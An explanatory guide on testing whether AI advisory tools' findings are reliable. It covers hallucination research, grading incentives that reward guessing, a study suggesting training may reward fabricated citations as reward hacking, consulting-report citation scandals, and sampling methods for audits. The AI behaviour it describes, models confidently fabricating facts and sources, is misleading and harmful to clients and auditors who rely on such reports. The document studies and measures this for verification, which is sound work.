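# How to check whether an AI advisory tool's findings are reliable

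## What these tools produce and how their findings fail

An AI advisory tool uses a language model to read evidence about an organisation, such as contracts, board minutes, ledgers, policies or interview transcripts, and to report findings or recommendations. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from patterns in a large body of earlier writing. The tool's output resembles an auditor's or consultant's report, listing weaknesses with a rating, a reason and a document reference for each.

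A finding is a conclusion in such a report, together with its rating and cited evidence. It usually contains several claims, which are the smallest statements that someone can check as true or false. For example, "In March the finance manager released three payments above £10,000 without the second signature that the policy requires; risk: high" is one finding. It contains separate claims about the month, the number of payments, their size, the missing signatures and the content of the policy. The rating is a judgement based on these claims, and it can be unreasonable even if all five are true.

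In a hypothetical example, a tool has written 20 reports on companies' internal controls, which are routines that prevent or catch error and fraud, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Each report has 60 findings and 300 checkable claims, so the set has 1,200 findings and 6,000 claims.

### From evidence to report

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. The guidance describes a hypothetical contract-review tool in enough detail to show where errors can enter.

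Software first loads the evidence by turning files and scans into text, cutting the text into segments and indexing them. If a scanner misreads 1,000 as 7,000, or a loader drops the second sheet of a workbook, the model works from false evidence and reaches a false finding even if its reasoning is flawless. People also introduce errors at this stage. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, although parts of it are no longer true.

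A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so many tools use a search component to retrieve the passages that seem relevant to each question. If the search finds a clause in a contract but misses the later amendment that cancelled it, the draft will describe the clause as in force and cite a real page for it.

The model then drafts, in two stages in the FRC's example. It extracts content that may signal risk, such as refund terms or contingent payments, and then evaluates the extracts that call for judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A calculator turns the results into a risk score, and contracts that score above a threshold go to the auditor. The FRC lists four ways this can go wrong: the prompt asks for the wrong content, the model fails to extract what the prompt asks for, the model misjudges what it has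 extracted, or the weights and the threshold are unsuitable. The people who wrote the prompt and set the weights are responsible for the first and last of these, so a test of the model alone would miss them.

The same model or another one may then review the draft. The FRC thinks even the same model can review the draft meaningfully if its prompt sets different priorities, though experiments are needed to show how fairly models judge work from their own family. Whichever model does the review, it cannot notice a passage that the search missed if it receives only the draft and the retrieved passages.

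Finally, the tool assembles and issues the report. At this stage, the model may invent a conclusion and attribute it to an earlier step, or a small early error may grow as later steps build on it. A reader can also misinterpret a sound report, which the FRC treats separately as misuse of output. For example, an auditor might mistake a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of the contracts themselves, and look no further.

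### The failures to test for

The FRC sorts the deficiencies of a language model's output into five kinds: hallucination, omission, distortion, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. Two more belong on the list: reliance on the prior (what the model expects from its training before it reads the evidence) and drift (a change over time in what the tool reports on the same or comparable evidence). The examples in the table use a hypothetical ledger of 400 large payments, three of which lack a second signature.

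| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content the model has made up, which neither the evidence nor a real source supports | The report describes a fourth payment that is not in the ledger |
| Omission | The evidence shows something that the report should contain but does not | The report leaves out the three payments |
| Distortion | The report misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | "Large payments routinely lack a second signature" |
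| Faulty reasoning | An argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The report infers fraud from the missing signatures alone |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or departs from earlier output without justification | The summary rates the risk high, the detailed page medium |
| Reliance on the prior | The finding follows from what is typical, whatever the evidence | The tool reports missing signatures at any small company, with or without the ledger |
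| Drift | Results on the same or comparable evidence change over time | The ledger that earned a "high" in March earns a "medium" in June |

The FRC names dependence on training data as one of four limitations of language models that cause the five deficiencies. The other three are no true understanding of meaning, finite capacity and a finite context window. Reliance on the prior should be listed separately because a finding that comes from the prior may be true. For example, small companies often do lack second signatures, so a checker who compares that finding with the ledger will pass it. The checker will discover that the tool would have reported the same thing anyway only by changing the ledger.

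Drift overlaps with what the FRC calls inconsistency, which covers unexplained departures from earlier outputs, and the guidance recommends version control to guard against problems that arise over time. But drift is a property of a series of reports. Each report may be coherent and defensible on its own while the standard behind the ratings gradually shifts, and a change may equally be an improvement.

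The categories also overlap, so anyone who counts failures needs a rule for borderline cases. One checker might call a wrong payment date a hallucination and another might call it a distortion, so their totals for each category will differ even though they read the same report.

### Why a fluent finding can lack support

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four language models on root-cause analysis of patient-safety incidents, which is close to the work of an advisory tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases, Grok 3 in 29%, GPT-4o in 32% and o3 in 61%. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates are weak evidence about current tools. The more lasting result is that all four models earned satisfactory scores for relevance, comprehensiveness and quality of justification despite these errors.

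Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation with two parts, one for each stage of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. The paper proves that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. The proof compares generating statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid:

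err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the misclassification rate when the model's own probabilities are used to classify statements in an equal mix of valid ones and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so |V|/|E| is also small, and the error rate must be at least roughly twice the misclassification rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

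A model learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur everywhere, but a one-off fact follows no pattern. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. A model can learn the layout and tone of an audit finding as it learns grammar, but the number of a particular invoice is a one-off fact, like a birthday. An advisory tool should take that number from the evidence, not from memory, so the theorem applies less directly here. When loading or retrieval has failed, however, the model has to guess the number, much as it would guess an unknown birthday.

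Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors persist through later training, which should remove them, because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, and guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Developers select models by these scores, which favors models that guess. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

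*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds an experiment in which four frontier models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. With a simple safeguard, each model answered twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's share of correct answers from 49% to 42% and reduced the other three models' accuracy too, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the safeguard. When each error lost one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three scores as well. The scoring rule therefore decides which method looks better. The researchers propose that tests state the penalty in the question. If an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds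 t; a penalty of 3 corresponds to 75%. The researchers did not train any model under the new rule, so its effect on the models themselves remains a prediction.

The argument applies by analogy to advisory work. A buyer grades the same way when they prefer a report with 60 confident findings to one with 45 findings and 15 entries marked "the documents do not settle this".

One objection is that better incentives help only if a model can tell its errors from its correct answers. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that Kalai and colleagues assume models have this access to their own uncertainty without establishing it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer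 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. In their simulation, with discrimination typical of published results, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. If a quarter of the 6,000 claims in the invented reports were wrong, the same reduction would remove 2,340 of the 4,500 correct ones.

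The scores reported by Kalai and colleagues allow a rough check. When GPT-5 withheld some answers, its wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, but it also lost a seventh of its correct ones. Disagreement between answers therefore carries some information about error. But a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong, and the simulation by Yona and colleagues starts from that error rate. The objection doesn't refute the point about grading, but it lowers what we can expect from it. Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt about an answer instead of withholding it, which suits an advisory report well enough if the doubt varies with the claim.

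Citations do not show that a finding is reliable either, because a model can fabricate them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, comparing base versions with versions that had further training after pretraining. In the main analysis of twelve model versions, asking for citations changed the fabrication rate of the further-trained versions by 47.8 percentage points more than that of the base versions. Naboulsi concludes that training had "possibly, but not proven" rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, since simply following the instruction to cite would produce the same result. The study is a single-author preprint on models of modest size.

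The FRC, by contrast, expects a model to fabricate less if it must cite a source for everything. The two positions are compatible, because the citations in the FRC's example point to numbered segments of documents that the tool has loaded. A simple program can confirm that segment 212 exists, but someone has to read the segment to find out whether it supports the claim.

### What each checker can see

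If one of the invented reports omitted the three payments without a second signature, a buyer could find them only by obtaining the ledger and reading it. With the report alone, she could look up its public sources and notice where its summary contradicts its detail, but neither check would reveal the missing payments.

Buyers who can submit test cases have a better method. They can add payments of this kind to a trial ledger (a planted defect) and check whether the tool reports them. They can also submit a ledger they know is in order (a clean control) and check whether the tool reports such payments anyway. They can repeat either test next month. The results show how often the tool fails, but seldom why.

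An internal auditor needs logs of each run to find the cause of a failure. With them, she can establish whether the ledger page loaded, whether the search returned it, and whether the first draft mentioned the payments before the second pass deleted them. If she also has a record of the tool's versions, she can match a shift in ratings to the date of an update.

An external auditor with access to the vendor can also test each component and examine the vendor's own test results. But the FRC observes that audit firms usually cannot obtain a model's training data, because the third party that supplies the model may not share it, and that the internal logic of other bought-in components may also be unavailable. Checkers at every level therefore have to infer reliance on the prior from the tool's behaviour.

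### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Whoever does the checking will make mistakes, and two numbers describe them. The detection rate is the share of real faults that a checker catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly marks as faulty. Say that a reviewer goes through the 300 claims in one of the invented reports, and that 30 of them in fact lack support:

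| | Reviewer marks the claim as faulty | Reviewer passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim lacks support | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Claim has support | 27 | 243 | 270 |
| Total | 51 | 249 | 300 |

The detection rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 27 out of 270, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who marked every claim would detect every fault. Even with a low false-alarm rate, more than half of the 51 marks are mistaken, because there are far more sound claims than faulty ones.

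The same table describes the tool itself if its rows hold companies' defective and sound controls instead of claims. To fill it in, the checker must already know which controls are defective. That knowledge can come from planted defects and clean controls, or from a reference set, which is a fixed collection of cases whose correct findings experts have already settled. The 6,000 claims cannot provide it because they leave out the weaknesses the tool missed. A reviewer could verify every claim correctly and still not know what share of the companies' weaknesses the tool had found.

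## Case reports of published advisory work with false sources

Between August 2025 and November 2026, outsiders found false or defective sources in reports by five large consulting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture. Governments paid for two of the reports, and the rest were marketing. All five firms have withdrawn or corrected the reports or said they would, but only Deloitte has confirmed using AI. The cases are useful because the reports are public, so anyone can repeat the checks, whereas an advisory tool's report on a company's ledgers usually stays private.

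### Reports that governments paid for

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte Australia to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000. DEWR published the 237-page report in August 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a non-existent book. He had never heard of the book, and it was outside her field. The report also cited non-existent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

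Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review published the story in late August. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, dated 26 September, which disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI system. Mint's *Deloitte's AI blunder in Australia should caution early adopters of this tech* identifies the system as OpenAI's GPT-4o. SightsIn Plus reports more than a dozen corrected references and footnotes, while Raconteur counts three fabricated citations plus the quotation. Both may be right, since a correction can fix a wrong detail as well as an invented paper. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR in a letter of 14 October, and a press article reposted by the blog Media Dragon (2025) quotes Deloitte's admission that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR's web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections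 on 3 February 2026.

Deloitte refunded only the final instalment of its A$440,000 fee, though Raconteur reports that it refunded the whole amount. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing that the instalment was A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens wanted a full refund. Their release also reports that the department learned of the errors from the media.

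The second case is a 526-page health workforce plan that Deloitte prepared for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador for just under C$1.6 million. In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited made-up papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Raconteur reports at least four non-existent sources. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that one of these researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy of Dalhousie University, said the paper bearing her name "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte Canada agreed to correct "a small number" of citations and stood by its recommendations. It denied that AI had written the report, but said staff had used it selectively to support some of the research citations. Any wider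 use of AI remains an allegation.

### Marketing reports

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, investigated the other four firms. According to the first instalment of its series *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which covers EY, GPTZero built an automated search that scans consulting firms' public reports for suspicious citations, and an employee then checked the results by hand.

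The counts in the table come from GPTZero. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports the count for EY, and *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports the count for Accenture. The firms' replies come from Dagens PS, The Indian Express and The Irish Times.

| Firm, report and date of exposure | Example of a false statement or source | Citations that failed | Firm's reply |
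|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada, *Points of Attack*, on fraud in loyalty schemes (May 2026) | A McKinsey report that does not exist | 16 of 27 | Withdrew the report and is reviewing how it came to be published; no client project was involved |
| KPMG, *Total Experience*, on AI in customer service (June 2026) | AI agents at the bank UBS, which disputes the description | 16 of 45, with 12 more doubtful and 12 too vague to trace | Withdrew the report and is reviewing the circumstances |
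| PwC Middle East, four reports on AI, government services and electric vehicles (July 2026) | A study of air quality in Riyadh that does not exist | 4, with no total given | Is updating "a limited number of supporting citations" |
| Accenture, *Leapfrogging Development*, on AI in African farming (November 2026) | Ghana in 47th place in an index that ranks it 141st | 15 of 89 | Will correct and reissue the report; blames human error |

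The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings on KPMG and PwC. It also contacted organisations that KPMG had described as users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect" and Swiss Federal Railways called those about it "not accurate", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. Transport for London called KPMG's description misleading. A spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said the description did not really match the press release that seemed to be its source, according to 444.hu's *Mesterséges intelligencia hallucinációival volt tele a mesterséges intelligencia előnyeiről szóló KPMG-jelentés* (2026).

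The role of AI is less certain. EY, KPMG and PwC have not publicly explained how the errors arose, and Accenture says there is no evidence that AI caused its errors. GPTZero infers AI use from the pattern of mistakes. For example, KPMG's reference list repeatedly paraphrases real titles, which a person copying them would be unlikely to do. There is more direct evidence in a PwC footnote, where a web address contains the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", so someone probably found that source through ChatGPT. Dagens PS notes that GPTZero itself says the Accenture analysis doesn't prove that AI wrote the text.

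### How the investigators traced citations

Citation tracing means following a reference to its source and checking whether the source exists, supports the claim, and is the right kind of source for it.

GPTZero's software checks whether a source exists by searching the web and academic databases (Fortune, 2026). For example, Accenture cited an *East African Journal of Digital Development*, which does not appear in Crossref or OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly publications. Consulting reports are harder to check than academic papers because their references are short. The references in KPMG's report gave no web addresses, and 40 of the 45 titles did not match the title of any real source.

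A dead link is weak evidence that a source was invented, because publishers move and delete pages. GPTZero's published definition of a false citation excludes dead links for this reason. Yet its EY investigation shows eight citations marked as hallucinated, and the stated reason for four of them is essentially that the link returns a "page not found" error. In one case, GPTZero concedes that the article may have been removed. A more careful checker would search for the title separately and look for the page in a web archive before deciding.

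To find out whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the source. PwC stated that China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles and cited the International Energy Agency. The agency's figure for 2024 was 3.58 million; 13 million was the number of electric cars sold in China since 2010, according to GPTZero. KPMG wrote that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents and cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

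GPTZero published two verdicts on KPMG's citations, one on whether each source exists and one on whether it supports the case study that cites it. Combining them gives the following table for the 33 citations that GPTZero could trace:

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
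| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 33 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with six of the sixteen "hallucinated" ones. The numbers are small, and GPTZero did not check every claim in the case studies, but they show why a buyer who has found a source still needs to check that it supports the claim. For example, KPMG's passage on UBS cites a real article by its correct title, so a program that only checks whether sources exist would pass it. But GPTZero found that the article does not describe AI agents, and UBS rejects the claim.

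The table also shows that "hallucinated" has a broad meaning here. GPTZero gave 16 KPMG citations that label because the title, author or date was wrong, but it found a probable real source for all of them. By the definition used earlier, only the wrong details are hallucinations. Raconteur describes the 16 EY citations as citing non-existent sources, which is mostly a different fault, so the two counts shouldn't be compared directly.

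The third question is whether the source is of a suitable kind. For a "real world success story" about AI agents at the bank JPMorgan, PwC cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers. According to the Financial Times article carried by the Irish Times, the press first reported the project in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. In such cases a checker should look for the original source. EY stated that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and attributed the statistic to two different companies on different pages. GPTZero traced it to a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. GPTZero also found the non-existent McKinsey report in the source list of a blog post published six months before EY's report. EY, or the AI it used, may therefore have copied a reference that someone else had made up.

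Readers can find some errors without tracing any sources. EY valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page, and on another gave the same figure for unredeemed points alone. EY had also written that 30–50% of points go unused, so if unredeemed points were worth $200 billion, all points would be worth at least $400 billion.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, and its posts end with an invitation to try its product. It claims that its software catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations and admits that the rate of false positives is "higher", without giving a figure. If sound citations far outnumber false ones, most of the software's warnings could be mistaken, so the manual check is essential. Readers can check most of GPTZero's verdicts on individual citations, because it names the source it compared, but they cannot check its estimate of a 72% chance that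 AI wrote EY's whole text, so that estimate deserves less weight.

### Whether corrections leave the findings unaffected

A note in the corrected Australian report states that the updates "in no way impact or affect" its content, findings and recommendations. Willison (2025), in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*, reproduces the note in full. A companion document, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), contains the same assurance. DEWR agreed that the report's substance was unaffected. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) countered that nobody can trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method.

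Deloitte's statement may mean that the wording of the findings did not change, which a reader could check by comparing the old and new versions. The comparison is worth making because the official descriptions of the corrections differ. DEWR at first described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Deloitte wrote in its note that it had also corrected errors in its summary of the Amato court proceeding. A reader would want to know whether any finding relied on that summary.

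The statement may also mean that the findings have as much support as Deloitte first claimed, but comparing the versions cannot settle whether they do. If a claim stays the same after its source turns out not to exist, either it had other support all along or it has none. SightsIn Plus reports that Rudge suspected some of the original claims had none. Replacing the false source with a real one doesn't resolve this, because a paper the team first read in September cannot be the reason it made the claim in July.

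To verify the statement, a reader would need Deloitte's working papers and a list that links each recommendation to its findings, claims and sources, with the false sources marked. The review compared the system with policy and business rules, so many findings may rest on those comparisons rather than on published literature. If the working papers show this, Deloitte is right about those findings. For findings that rest on law or research, the reader would also need to know which passages the AI drafted, what material it had, and when someone first read each replacement source. Ideally, someone other than Deloitte would do this checking. Until it is done, Deloitte's assurance remains unverified, though it is plausible for some findings.

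Deloitte Canada's similar assurance can be tested more directly, because The Independent found that the plan had drawn on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Anyone with the calculations could remove the figures that came from those papers and see whether the conclusions hold. For example, a plan might recommend a $10,000 bonus per nurse because a paper found that such bonuses prevent one resignation for every five nurses. If each resignation costs $60,000, the bonus saves $12,000 per nurse and pays for itself. That recommendation depends entirely on the paper. If the paper doesn't exist, the true effect is unknown, and if the bonus prevents only one resignation for every ten nurses, it saves $6,000 per nurse and loses money.

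### How common such errors are

These cases do not show how often consulting reports contain false sources. GPTZero picked out reports because their citations looked suspicious, so EY's 16 of 27 isn't evidence about a typical report. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many reports GPTZero scanned, and its posts on EY, KPMG and PwC don't give the number. The seven reports in the table of marketing cases would be 0.7% of the total if GPTZero had scanned 1,000 reports, or 14% if it had scanned 50. A list of known cases also leaves out every error that a firm caught before publication, as Dagens PS points out.

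Researchers have better counts for academic papers, because they know how many papers they examined. Raconteur summarises a 2026 study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in about one in 176 biomedical papers (56.9 per 10,000), a twelvefold rise since 2023. It also cites a study that found 146,932 hallucinated citations in major repositories in 2025, including 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of papers and the second a share of citations. These figures are worth checking against the studies themselves, since Raconteur misstates the Deloitte refund.

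In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned all 4,841 papers accepted by a leading AI conference. They confirmed at least 100 hallucinated citations that had passed peer review, or roughly one for every 48 papers. These counts suggest that false references are uncommon in research papers as a whole but no longer rare. They can't be applied to consulting, where the authors, reviewers and citation style are different.

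False references are also the easiest errors for an outsider to find. Rudge needed only the published report and his knowledge of a colleague's work. If a tool misreads a clause in a confidential contract but cites the correct page, no outsider will notice, and the client will notice only by reading the clause. If the tool omits something, there is no footnote to check.

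## Tests of findings against sources and expert answers

A client who holds the underlying documents can check far more than an outsider who traces published references. She can open the page a finding cites and compare it with what the tool wrote. Checking all 6,000 claims in the 20 invented reports this way would take too long, so testers check a random sample and estimate the error rate from it.

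### Checking a sample of claims

The tester splits every finding into its claims, then numbers them and uses a random-number generator to choose which to check. If she chose them herself, she might favour claims that look suspicious or are easy to verify, and the result would not apply to the rest.

The numbered list should include claims without a citation. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports written by AI, criticises earlier tests for checking only claims with an explicit citation. Its method traces a claim back to the other claims it depends on and looks for citations there. For example, a report's summary may call payment controls weak without a citation, but base that claim on a later page that cites the ledger.

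An expert then reads the cited passage and marks the claim. Say that the tool wrote "three payments above £10,000 lack a second signature" and cited page 14 of the ledger:

| Mark | What the expert finds on page 14 |
|---|---|
| Supported | Three payments above £10,000, none with a second signature |
| Partly supported | Three payments without a second signature, one of them for only £9,400 |
| Contradicted | Second signatures on all three payments |
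| Unsupported | A list of suppliers, with no payments |
| Unchecked | Nothing, because the page is missing from the file |

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-written research reports, uses a similar set of marks. A language model does the marking, but a human expert could also follow its instructions. The checker marks a citation "partial" if the source supports only one part of the claim, and does not count a claim as contradicted because the source could not be obtained. If another document supports the claim, the checker records the claim as true but still marks the original citation as defective.

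Experts can disagree about these marks, so a second expert should mark some of the same claims without seeing the first expert's answers. The share of claims on which they agree can mislead. If each expert marked 90% of claims as supported at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

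Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. With a kappa this low, the tester should rewrite the marking instructions before trusting any error count. A third expert can settle the disputed claims, but the tester should calculate the published kappa from the marks made before any discussion.

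### How much a sample can show

Suppose the experts check 60 claims and find no errors. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that all 60 claims are sound is (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this bound. Nearly 300 of the 6,000 claims could therefore be false even though the experts found no errors in their sample.

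If the experts find 6 errors in 100 claims, the best estimate of the error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 2.2%, a sample of 100 would contain six or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 12.6%, the sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Claims checked | Errors found | 95% bound or interval | False claims this implies among 6,000 |
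|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Up to 5% | Up to about 290 |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1% | Up to about 60 |
| 100 | 6 | 2% to 13% | About 130 to 760 |
| 400 | 24 | 4% to 9% | About 230 to 530 |

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width of the interval. The figures in all four rows hold only if the experts' marks are correct and an error in one claim does not make an error in another more or less likely.

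The second assumption often fails for claims from the same report. If the loader dropped the second sheet of a workbook, every claim that depends on that sheet may be wrong. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims checked per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. If ρ is 0.2 and the tester checks 20 claims from each of three reports, the design effect is 4.8. The 60 claims then provide only as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones, and finding no errors gives an upper bound of about 21% on the error rate. Checking three claims from each of 20 reports instead lowers the design effect to 1.4 and the bound to about 7%.

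Drawing claims at random from all 6,000 avoids the problem if the buyer only wants the error rate in those 20 reports. But if she wants to predict the error rate in next year's reports, her evidence still comes from only 20 companies.

High-risk findings need their own sample because a general sample contains so few of them. If the tool rated 60 of its 1,200 findings as high risk, a random sample of 100 would include about five of them. Even if all five were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for high-risk findings would be 45%. Checking all 60 would be better. If 9 of them are wrong, along with 6 in a sample of 100 from the other 1,140, the overall error rate is about 6.5%, but the rate for high-risk findings is 15%. Experts should also rate the sampled lower-risk findings themselves, since the tool may have given a serious weakness a low rating.

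### Measuring omissions with a reference set

Checking the tool's claims cannot reveal what it left out, so experts have to read the evidence and make their own list of what a good report should contain.

To build a reference set, at least two experts read each company's documents without seeing the tool's report. Each lists the weaknesses, and they then agree on a final list. The tester runs the tool on the same documents and compares its findings with that list. If the tool reports 72 of 100 listed weaknesses, its detection rate is 72%, with a confidence interval of roughly 62% to 81%. The set should also record controls that the experts judged sound, so that the tester can calculate the false-alarm rate.

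The comparison needs rules about what counts as a match. If the experts wrote "payments above £10,000 lack a second signature" and the tool wrote "approval of payments is weak", a lenient marker might accept the match but a strict one might not. The tool may also report a weakness that is not on the experts' list. This could be a false alarm or something the experts missed, so someone has to check the evidence before counting it as either.

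The two experts' separate lists can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses both of them missed. Suppose one lists 50 weaknesses, the other lists 48, and 40 appear on both. Together they have found 58. A method that biologists use to count wild animals gives an estimated total of 50 × 48 / 40 = 60, so about two weaknesses are missing. The estimate relies on the experts missing things independently. If some weaknesses are hard for anyone to spot, the true number is higher.

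### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Independent researchers have applied these methods to commercial products in law, where checkers can look up the sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States. The products and models it tested are now old, but its design is still instructive.

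The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so they could not pick questions that made a tool look bad. Eighty were general legal research questions, and 70 concerned law that varies between courts or has changed over time. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and marked the answers themselves.

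The researchers called an answer accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it, incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for its key claims, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Hallucinations included misreadings as well as invented content. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held.

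| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

A person who had not marked the original answers re-marked 48 of them using only the written instructions. The new marks matched the original ones on 41 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77, which the researchers call substantial agreement. Still, with seven disagreements in 48 answers, a gap of a few points between two products could depend on who did the marking. The gap between Westlaw and Lexis is larger. With 202 questions, the confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 27% to 40% for Westlaw and 12% to 23% for Lexis.

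These are rates per answer, so longer answers tend to score worse. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw had more chances to make an error. If both tools made independent errors at the same rate per word, the difference in length alone would raise a 17% error rate to about 26%. By this rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap. A rate per claim would have made the comparison fairer.

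Thomson Reuters disputed the study because the first version covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on guides and checklists instead of court decisions and statutes. The company said that research into primary law was "not its intended use" and that AI-Assisted Research was the right product to test, according to a statement in the LawSites article *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that product three times. It granted access after the first version came out, and the retest produced the Westlaw results in the table.

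The objection had some merit. A tool without court decisions will leave many legal questions unanswered, and Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions it was asked. However, LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the product the company recommended hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024). Both figures could be correct, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether the vendors had eliminated hallucinations, as some had claimed. They say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail across all lawyers' queries. Outsiders can repeat the Stanford test, but they would need Thomson Reuters' questions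 and marking rules to check the 90%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025) is a later version of the Stanford paper and gives the same range of 17% to 33% for the same products, so it is not a new measurement. Newer figures come from Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems. Its first legal test scored four tools on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data, by comparing their responses with reference answers. LexisNexis withdrew from the parts that Vals published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

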